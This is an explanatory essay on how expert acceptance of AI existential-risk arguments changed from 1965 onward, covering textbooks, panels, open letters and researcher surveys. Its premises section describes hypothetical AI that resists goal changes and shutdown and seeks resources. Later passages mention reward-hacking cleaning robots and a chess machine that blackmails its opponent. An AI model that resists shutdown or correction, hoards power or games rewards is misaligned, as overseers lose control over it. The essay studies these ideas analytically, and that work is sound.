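# How expert acceptance of AI existential-risk arguments has changed over time

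## What are the arguments, and what counts as accepting them?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or will permanently and severely reduce humanity's control over its future. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a sufficiently capable machine could design its own successors. For decades afterwards, most discussion took place outside universities, in popular books, on internet forums and at a few small institutes. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026 some AI companies were openly trying to build AI that could design its own successors, as Good had described.

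Two experts who both say that AI worries them may agree on very little. This makes it hard to say how far expert opinion has moved in those sixty years without first defining the argument and what a person has to believe to count as accepting it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, causing what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1962) had sketched the same loop a few years earlier. He began with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaled it up at growing expense to "the baby Newton and better", and then proposed teaching it how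 it was built and asking it for a larger and cheaper design.

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expressed his worry in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers (2010) quoted the passage in *The Singularity* but stopped just before the proviso. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig included it when they quoted Good in the standard AI textbook, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

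Chalmers, a philosopher, turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises to show what an opponent has to deny. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that, soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. All three assume that no disaster, unwillingness or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The third premise depends on Good's loop, and the whole argument assumes that one can compare intelligence across very different systems, which Chalmers granted for the sake of argument.

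The argument so far leaves open what a superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would do. Chalmers listed both curing diseases and ending the human race as possibilities. To conclude that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, the argument also needs claims about the AI's goals.

### The risk argument

Writers divide the argument differently, but most versions contain these premises:

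1. People can build AI much more capable than themselves.
2. They may do so within decades, and the final stretch may be quick.
3. The goals of such a system need not match human goals, because high intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. Most goals give a capable system reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
5. Developers may fail to give the system the goals they intend, and may then fail to contain it.
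6. The failure could be irreversible.

Chalmers argued that such AI is possible because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be a human-level AI. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the whole case, relies more on hardware and precedent. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human in three days. Few researchers now dispute that such AI is possible. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) finds it very hard to name a concrete task that his fellow AI researchers would confidently say AI will remain unable to do for long.

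Predictions about timing have a worse record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who later co-founded MIRI, predicted in 1996 that the intelligence explosion would come by 2021. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it before 2040. In 2025, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Conitzer reports that recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop, has gone from a theoretical idea to a company plan within a few years. In a small test of his own, a single prompt was enough for an ordinary commercial AI to train a small language model from scratch, and it then improved the model when he asked. The test shows that AI can carry out many of the steps, but the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so it is still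 an open question whether AI can build something better than itself.

The third premise rests on the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could be highly intelligent in this sense and still care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom was explicit that it does not settle how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal. Someone can therefore fully accept it and still think that the AI people build will turn out fine.

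*Instrumental convergence*, which supplies the fourth premise, is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, but an example appears earlier, in *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introduction to Yudkowsky's programme. Suppose an AI has one fixed, absolute goal, to paint cars green, and the factory switches to red. The AI predicts that with a new goal it would paint cars red, which is a bad outcome by its current goal, so it resists the change even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. It would resist shutdown for the same reason, because it can't paint cars while it is off, and it would seek money, computing power and influence because they help with nearly any project. The 2001 article treated the problem as avoidable with modest effort, by building the AI to treat its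 goals as uncertain and open to correction, but MIRI is now far more pessimistic. The thesis also comes in weaker and stronger forms, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that anyone has established one strong enough for the argument.

The fifth premise needs more support than the two before it because it is about real developers. MIRI argues for it on the grounds that engineers do not write a modern AI's goals down. They train a large network until its behaviour looks right, and several different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced a taste for sugar and fat. That taste matched good nutrition until people invented junk food. Choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue and getting any chosen goal into the system are separate difficulties, and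 MIRI adds that developers may not survive a failed first attempt with superintelligence. In Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the corresponding premise is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. That explains why someone might release a dangerous system without being reckless or stupid.

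Short summaries tend to skip the premise of irreversibility. Carlsmith treated power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage and power-seeking that permanently disempowers nearly everyone as separate steps, and the gap between them is large. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) name three possible endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and permanent disempowerment of people who may be alive and even prosperous. People live scattered across the planet and adapt, so anyone arguing for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, an AI resisting shutdown in a laboratory test is relevant to the fourth premise but not to the sixth.

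Authors who accept much the same argument differ widely in confidence. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares made that case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) present a similar argument in five claims in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation says it is not certain that AI could cause extinction, but still ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

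### From Friendly AI to alignment

The field that grew up around the fifth premise has changed its name, which affects how one reads the record of opinion. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition leaves the mechanism open, but Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI staying limited in intelligence or believing something false, since such solutions would fail as the system improved. He was this strict because, in his default scenario, the first AI to rewrite itself past the human level gains the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world (quoted in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field).

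"Alignment" began to replace "Friendly AI" in late 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recalled that Russell had suggested the word, and that MIRI's drafts changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014. Another contributor asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name of the problem. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* dates the term's wider use to 2018, when a newsletter and then a research forum adopted it.

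Today alignment usually means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, whether that system is a superintelligence or a chatbot that ignores instructions. Almost everyone who worked on Friendly AI in 2001 believed something close to the risk argument, but a person can work on alignment in 2026 without believing any of it. The field's growth is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems.

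### Levels of acceptance

Accepting the argument might mean at least five things. A person may find it coherent, meaning that the conclusion would follow if the premises held and none of them is absurd. She may think it worth researching. She may give the conclusion a probability too large to ignore, just as an engineer would not ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance that a dam will fail. She may think catastrophe is more likely than not. Or she may think the risk calls for action now, such as binding rules or slower development.

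Dr. Maren, an invented researcher, trains language models at a university and puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%. She wants far more safety research, but she rejects the intelligence explosion because she thinks that experiments and chip factories take time no matter who designs them. She finds the argument for existential risk coherent and worth researching, and she would call 5% too large to ignore, but she does not think catastrophe is likely. We cannot tell whether she wants action now, because a person can ask for more research and still oppose any restriction on development. Accepting one level also does not always require accepting the ones below it. 80,000 Hours calls for action without claiming that catastrophe is likely, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

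Nor does her 5% mean that she finds the premises weak. Suppose she reads each "may" in the list as "will", is certain of the first premise, and gives each of the other five a 55% chance on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying gives 0.55⁵, or about 5%. She thinks every step more likely than not and the conclusion improbable. (The product leaves out routes to extinction that bypass the list, so her total should be somewhat higher.)

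Dr. Maren's view of Good's loop shows why accepting the conclusion differs from accepting a particular argument for it. The loop is one reason to expect superintelligence, but she may think that ordinary progress will produce it over forty years. Or she may fear risks that don't involve a power-seeking machine, such as those Sienicki and Sienicki also discuss: harmful human use, competition that pushes companies to deploy unsafe systems, and a gradual handover of decisions that nobody can later reverse. Conversely, a philosopher can endorse both of Bostrom's theses and still expect developers to solve alignment in time. So a successful refutation of Good or Bostrom should lower an expert's estimate of the risk only as far as the estimate depended on their arguments, and counting worried experts doesn't measure how many of them either author persuaded.

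### Whose opinion, and how to observe it

No profession covers all six premises. Machine-learning researchers know how developers train systems and what those systems can do, which is relevant to the premises about capability, timing and the difficulty of alignment. Philosophers are better placed to test the claims about goals and whether each step follows from the last. Forecasters, who make predictions that others can score, have practice assigning probabilities, but mostly to events a few years away. Safety specialists study the whole argument, but many entered the field because it had already convinced them, so their agreement partly reflects who joined.

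Conitzer finds it much harder to sort people into these groups now than he did in 2017. A meeting that year at Asilomar, California, brought together people from industry, academic AI researchers who were cautious because their field had overpromised before, and futurists, one of whom sat down next to him and asked when he expected the intelligence explosion.

Four kinds of evidence show what these experts think, but they capture different levels of acceptance. Surveys can reach researchers who would never write about the subject and ask them for a numerical estimate, although the results depend on who replies and how the question is worded. Signed statements identify people who endorse a view. The signatories in 2023 included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living AI scientists. But the statement was one sentence about priorities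 and gave no probability or argument, so Dr. Maren could sign it without changing her mind about anything.

Textbooks and journals show what a field considers fit to teach and debate. MIRI noted in the early 2010s that Russell and Norvig's textbook, then used at 1,200 universities, had three and a half pages on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race, but only a paragraph or two on each of five other risks, including unemployment. This is good evidence for "coherent" and fair evidence for "worth researching", but it is little evidence of how probable Russell and Norvig, let alone their readers, thought the outcome.

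Career choices are harder to fake, because people have to give something up to make them. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". One resignation shows how strongly one person holds a view, but not how many people share it. Staying in a job is even harder to interpret. Conitzer has met AI researchers who, when asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as they did before.

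## How did AI researchers receive the arguments before 2023?

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was drawing on the writer Samuel Butler, who had raised the idea in 1863. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a more exact warning in 1960, after he saw a checkers program learn to beat its creator, Arthur Samuel. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. Russell and Norvig quote Turing and Wiener in the opening chapter of the 2020 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*.

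### Warnings with little follow-up

For about fifty years, very few AI researchers did anything with these warnings. Good found it curious in 1965 that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and Russell reminded his colleagues of this about half a century later in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. This is an example of instrumental convergence, but it remained an anecdote. Other researchers accepted the forecast and didn't mind it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

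Researchers' silence about the arguments is hard to interpret, because they may have rejected them or never considered them. Russell's recollections suggest the second explanation, at least in his own case. In the Edge interview *Defining Intelligence*, he recalls writing his first chess program in 1975, when he already knew about runaway machines from *2001* and *Star Trek*. But he was "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist" and gave little thought to control. If other researchers were like him, the field had never decided whether the arguments were sound.

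In the early 2000s, Friendly AI was discussed mainly at Yudkowsky's institute and on the internet, where most AI researchers had no reason to look. In his May 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander recalled that the usual response in 2007 was to come back when someone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed this.

Two papers published in 2008 gave academics something to cite. In a chapter of an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky argued that designers must build friendliness into AI from the start and expect their designs to contain mistakes. Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, set out the idea behind instrumental convergence and warned that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. Russell and Norvig cited both papers within a year.

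### The AAAI panel

The first official response came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked the panel to consider the possible loss of human control and to examine Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. After months of emails and phone calls, the panel met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

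The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures had three groups. One considered the pace of progress and the question of control, another considered nearer-term problems such as malicious software that learns, and the third considered law and ethics. In their August report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group on control suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention back to shorter-term challenges. But the members also agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

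The panel clearly did not think catastrophe was likely. It thought some related research, such as verifying software, was worth doing, but that work is useful whether or not anyone fears superintelligence. We can't tell from the report whether the members considered the probability too large to ignore, since "low" might mean one in ten or one in a million. Horvitz said in a radio interview that the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance was small.

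Horvitz and Selman also do not say how many members shared the scepticism. David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, apparently did not share it. According to Slate Star Codex, he told another researcher that the singularity would definitely happen and could come within a couple of decades, and a newspaper reported him calling it an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

The two chairs gave almost none of the reasoning behind the panel's conclusion. The closest they came was a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which biologists held during a moratorium on recombinant DNA research. They wrote that the biologists faced sudden advances, whereas AI scientists openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". If slow progress was the main reason for the panel's scepticism, faster progress should have weakened it. A fuller statement might have shown whether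 it was the main reason, but the chairs had described their report as interim, and it still carried that label when an academic volume on the singularity reprinted it (Horvitz and Selman, 2012, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*).

Researchers also discussed the subject at other mainstream venues over the next few years. At the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, Russell, in *The Future of AI*, told the audience that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". His panellists included Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI, and Thrun, who had sat on the 2009 panel. The following year Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI and its effects. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed eighteen topics, including loss of control.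 He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research could make them less likely. He still thought research might show the fears to be baseless, but he was now treating the matter as an open question, whereas the 2009 panel had wanted to explain to the public why scientists were comfortable.

### One textbook over 25 years

Successive editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook offer a way to follow the change, because each returns to the subject. Two passages that Russell later put on his slides, without labelling them, seem to come from the first edition, published in 1995. One borrows from *Small World*, a David Lodge novel in which a character confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking, "What if you were right?" The passage adds that AI researchers can be just as confused by the question "What if you succeed?" The other passage mentions the suggestion,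 from futurists such as Moravec, that humanity's survival may seem less important once it has created higher intelligences, and ends with "Something to think about, anyway."

Russell told Edge that in 1994 he saw an obvious problem of control but did not understand exactly why people would fail to solve it.

The second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003) was blunter than the first. Its chapter *Philosophical Foundations* lists six risks: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of being unique, lost privacy, lost accountability, and the possibility that "the success of AI might mean the end of the human race". Russell and Norvig added that if AI's effects were more likely to be bad than good, researchers would have a moral duty to redirect their work. The field's main textbook therefore listed extinction as a risk six years before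 the AAAI panel reported its scepticism.

In 2009 the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook kept the heading and gave three ways AI might be more dangerous than ordinary software. It could misread the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. It could pursue a badly chosen goal. For example, a system told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, because people always find some way to suffer. Or its learning could lead to behaviour that nobody intended, which Russell and Norvig considered the most serious risk and the only one unique to AI. On this third risk, they summarised the views of Good, Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

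Readers have described the 2009 discussion as a survey of other people's opinions, and it partly is. But according to MIRI, which reproduced much of the section, the authors ended with their own conclusion that even a program that only plays chess or proves theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. Still, they put the discussion near the back of the book, in a chapter on philosophy.

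The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook moves the subject to the first chapter and uses it to criticize the field. Russell and Norvig write that most AI research follows a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. They call this "probably not the right model in the long run", because nobody can write down a complete and correct objective for the real world. A self-driving car whose only objective was safety would never leave the garage. A chess machine able to reason beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power, and they point out that neither act would be insane if winning were its only objective.

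They add that if success means people give up control of their future, perhaps work on AI should stop. They don't endorse stopping, though, because people design these systems, and a machine that took control would be the result of a design failure. They favour building machines that try to achieve human objectives while accounting for their own uncertainty about what those objectives are. They admit that almost all the technical material in the book still follows the standard model.

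By 2020, the authors clearly thought the problem was worth researching and wanted to change how the field defines itself, but they gave no probability of catastrophe. The textbook is also a weaker measure of the field's opinion in 2020 than in 2003, because Russell had become the best-known academic advocate of the risk argument. Lecturers may have kept assigning the book for its chapters on search and learning.

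### From *Superintelligence* to *Human Compatible*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) was the first detailed, book-length academic treatment of the argument. Bostrom is a philosopher, so the book is not evidence of what AI researchers believed, but Russell and Norvig name it as one reason concern spread, alongside public warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk. Journalists noticed that none of those four was an AI researcher, and *Popular Science* told its readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence.

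In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who studied long-term risk. Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, said in a talk there that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving within his listeners' lifetimes, and that such systems "will not be under our control". The open letter that followed was much milder, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" so that systems do what people want. An attached agenda covered topics from employment and law to the control of very capable machines.

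Thousands of people signed the letter, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and both chairs of the AAAI panel. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, although he described questions about the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". He could sign without contradicting himself because the letter did not mention extinction and gave no probability. The signatures show wide agreement that making AI safe is worth researching, but not that the signatories accepted the risk argument.

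Alexander published his list on Slate Star Codex that May to answer the claim that no real expert was worried. He included only full professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies, and only if they had made several strong statements. He listed ten living researchers, among them Russell, McAllester, Sutton, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. Legg expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

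The list refutes the claim that no leading researcher took the subject seriously. It doesn't show what proportion did, because Alexander looked for people who agreed. His criteria also covered belief in "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", which are different beliefs. Moravec qualified although he looked forward to a world run by machines. The entry for Andrew Davison, a computer vision researcher, is mostly about how fast technology was improving, and he said only that he was not in the "super-optimistic camp".

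Alexander also claimed that the two sides hardly disagreed. Sceptics said that human-level AI was far away and that banning research would be foolish, and most of the worried people agreed with both points. When asked to clarify his position, LeCun said that people should think about the risk and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very distant. Alexander thought the real dispute was over when to start preparing, which depended on whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to respond in time. This understates their disagreement. "We should think about it" can mean a few academics writing papers or a large part of the field changing direction, and Alexander saw little evidence that most researchers had understood the possibility of a sudden takeoff.

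By 2016, a year after the open letter, few people had changed their work. The World Economic Forum article *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016) estimated that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers, or 1%, worked full time on how AI systems with many skills might fail. The article gives no method for the estimate, and its author worked on the problem himself.

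*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, made it easier to join them. In it, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, described five ways a learning system can cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as their running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because it earns reward for seeing no mess. It might try dangerous experiments, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also behave badly in surroundings unlike those it trained in, or drift from what people want because they can't check its work often enough.

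In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues said that AI accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can make the discussion needlessly speculative. The paper is strong evidence that researchers at leading laboratories thought safety was worth researching, but by design it does not address whether they expected a catastrophe.

A White House report on AI took a similar position that October. The report, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), said that harmful superintelligence deserved "some attention", but that the longer-term concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". It advised the government to build its capacity by working on current security, privacy and safety problems.

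In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The attendees discussed a long list of draft principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Under one principle, planning for risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", should match their expected impact. Under another, there should be strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in capability. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the principles.

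These principles are closer to the risk argument than anything in the 2015 letter, since they mention existential risk and Good's loop directly. But they are conditional, so a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion can agree that precautions should match the expected impact and conclude that almost none are needed. The organisers had chosen whom to invite, but many leading researchers were now willing to endorse rules for an event whose "low likelihood" the AAAI panel had wanted to explain to the public in 2009.

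Russell's book *Human Compatible* followed in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued it partly as "a crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought the subject worth writing books about. But the book is evidence about only one top scientist, and Russell had been asking the question since 1994. His own view was stronger. He thought that if AI kept its current form, success could well be catastrophic for the human race. But he did not describe his colleagues as persuaded, and his 2019 article making that case in IEEE Spectrum was titled *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

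### Why the change came then

By 2014, Turing's warning was more than sixty years old and Yudkowsky's programme was more than ten years old, so the existence of the argument can't explain the timing, though four other causes may.

Better results from machine learning are the most obvious reason why concern spread. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Russell and Norvig list "recent advances in deep learning" first among their reasons for the spread of concern. A contrast in tone supports their explanation. In 2009 the chairs of the AAAI panel wrote of disappointing progress, whereas about five years later Russell was telling audiences that progress was accelerating, though he also said that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent. The results made it easier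 to believe that people could build very capable AI. They did not directly support the premises about goals and control, which Yudkowsky and Omohundro had argued for before deep learning became successful.

Prominent sponsors seem to have made the subject respectable. Russell reported that senior researchers who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking" that it needed serious attention. If he was right, part of the change from 2014 to 2017 was in what researchers were willing to say, and their opinions had changed earlier or by less. But Russell was trying to win over his colleagues when he wrote this, so he had an interest in reporting that others privately agreed. Some firmer evidence comes from DeepMind, whose founders made an ethics board a condition of joining Google in 2014.

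Funding for safety research grew at about the same time. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, gave over $5.5 million for a centre at Berkeley that Russell would lead, according to the Future of Life Institute. These grants let professors hire students and let young researchers work on safety without leaving academia. They explain why more people worked on the problem better than they explain why anyone believed in it. They can't have caused Russell's concern, which was twenty years older, and they were small for the industry. Google had paid about $500 million for DeepMind alone.

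The arguments also gained acceptance because researchers restated the problem in terms their colleagues already used. The old version described a machine taking over the world. Russell argued that a machine would be dangerous if it competently pursued the wrong objective, even without malice, consciousness or a robot army. He said that controlling AI should be as ordinary a part of AI research as containment is of fusion research. In a Scientific American article, he turned Wiener's warning into the design question of whether people can build AI systems whose goals do not conflict with their own.

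A problem put this way can have theorems. The 2020 textbook contains one about a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman named Harriet. Let *u* be the value of the booking to Harriet, which may be negative. Robbie does not know *u* but has a probability density *P*(*u*) over it. The expected value of simply making the booking is

EU(book) = ∫₋∞⁰ *P*(*u*) *u* d*u* + ∫₀^∞ *P*(*u*) *u* d*u*.

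The first integral covers the cases in which Harriet would dislike the booking, and the second covers those in which she would like it. Now suppose that Robbie checks with her first. If *u* is positive, she lets it go ahead. If *u* is negative, she switches it off, which has a value of zero. The expected value of checking is therefore

EU(check) = 0 + ∫₀^∞ *P*(*u*) *u* d*u*.

The missing integral can't be positive, so checking is at least as good as booking, and it is strictly better if Robbie thinks Harriet might dislike the room. For example, if Robbie thinks there is a 60% chance that the booking is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, booking has an expected value of 2 and checking has an expected value of 6. If Robbie is certain that she wants the room, it gains nothing by letting her switch it off.

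The result addresses the worry that a machine will resist shutdown, but only in a simple model. It assumes that Harriet knows what she wants, that asking her has no downside, and that Robbie already cares only about what is good for her. Getting a real system to care only about a person's good is most of the difficulty in the fifth premise, and the theorem does not help with it. But a graduate student can relax one of the assumptions and publish what follows, which nobody could do with Turing's remark about machines taking control.

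Russell's history is the best evidence that restating the arguments mattered. He saw the problem of control in 1994 but did little about it in public for almost twenty years. He says he did not understand how control would fail. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is further evidence, since it left out the extreme scenarios by design. It is harder to say how much each of the four causes contributed, because they arrived within a few years of one another and often through the same people. Russell, for example, was a sponsor, a recipient of the money and an author of the restatement.

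## What do repeated surveys of AI researchers show?

In 1972, when few AI researchers wrote about these warnings, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. He asked, among other things, about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, took this result from Michie's own account, which is very brief and gives no exact percentages. The result is weak evidence against the idea that the field had considered the argument and rejected it.

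Later polls mostly asked when machines would match people. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they would never do so. People who believe that have little reason to think about what superintelligence would do.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

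In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, 49% among those who had attended one on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29% among the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, and 10% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences.

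Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040, while the median answer among the most-cited authors was 2050. Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to assume that such a machine will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

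On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe and another 13% chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. Together these are the "one in three" in the paper's abstract. The average for an existential catastrophe was 24% among the AGI attendees and 18% among the philosophy attendees, but 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. Since 115 of the 170 replies came from the two conference groups, the overall average mostly reflects their views.

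Müller and Bostrom call this a difference between theoretical and technical groups, but they also say that the vast majority of the AGI attendees did technical work. A more likely explanation is that the first two groups had chosen to attend conferences about general AI or its philosophy, and the other two had not. The survey's better estimate for AI researchers in general is therefore 6% to 8%, although it comes from only 55 people. These figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and Müller and Bostrom did not publish medians for this question.

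### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run a larger survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), several times with nearly the same questions. It goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they are interested in the distant future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and compare them with 2016.

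In 2016 AI Impacts and its partners invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, or 21%. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors who had published there the year before, and 738 replied, or 17%. In 2023 they invited every author they could find from six venues and offered $50 each. This time 2,778 replied, or 15% of the working email addresses. Most participants saw only a random selection of the questions, so many of the results are based on fewer answers.

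Everyone, however, got the question about outcomes, which closely follows Müller and Bostrom's. Participants assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% probability among the same five outcomes, with "human extinction" now given as an example of "extremely bad". The definition of high-level machine intelligence was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

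Each participant estimated when this event would happen by giving three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are when the averaged curve reaches 50%. The table also includes a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite because it used the same five outcomes.

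| Survey | Replies (response rate) | "Extremely bad": median | "Extremely bad": mean | Gave it at least 10% | Want more safety research | Even chance that machines outperform people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | – | 18% | – | – | – |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 (29%) | – | 8% | – | – | – |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | – | – | 49% | 2061 |
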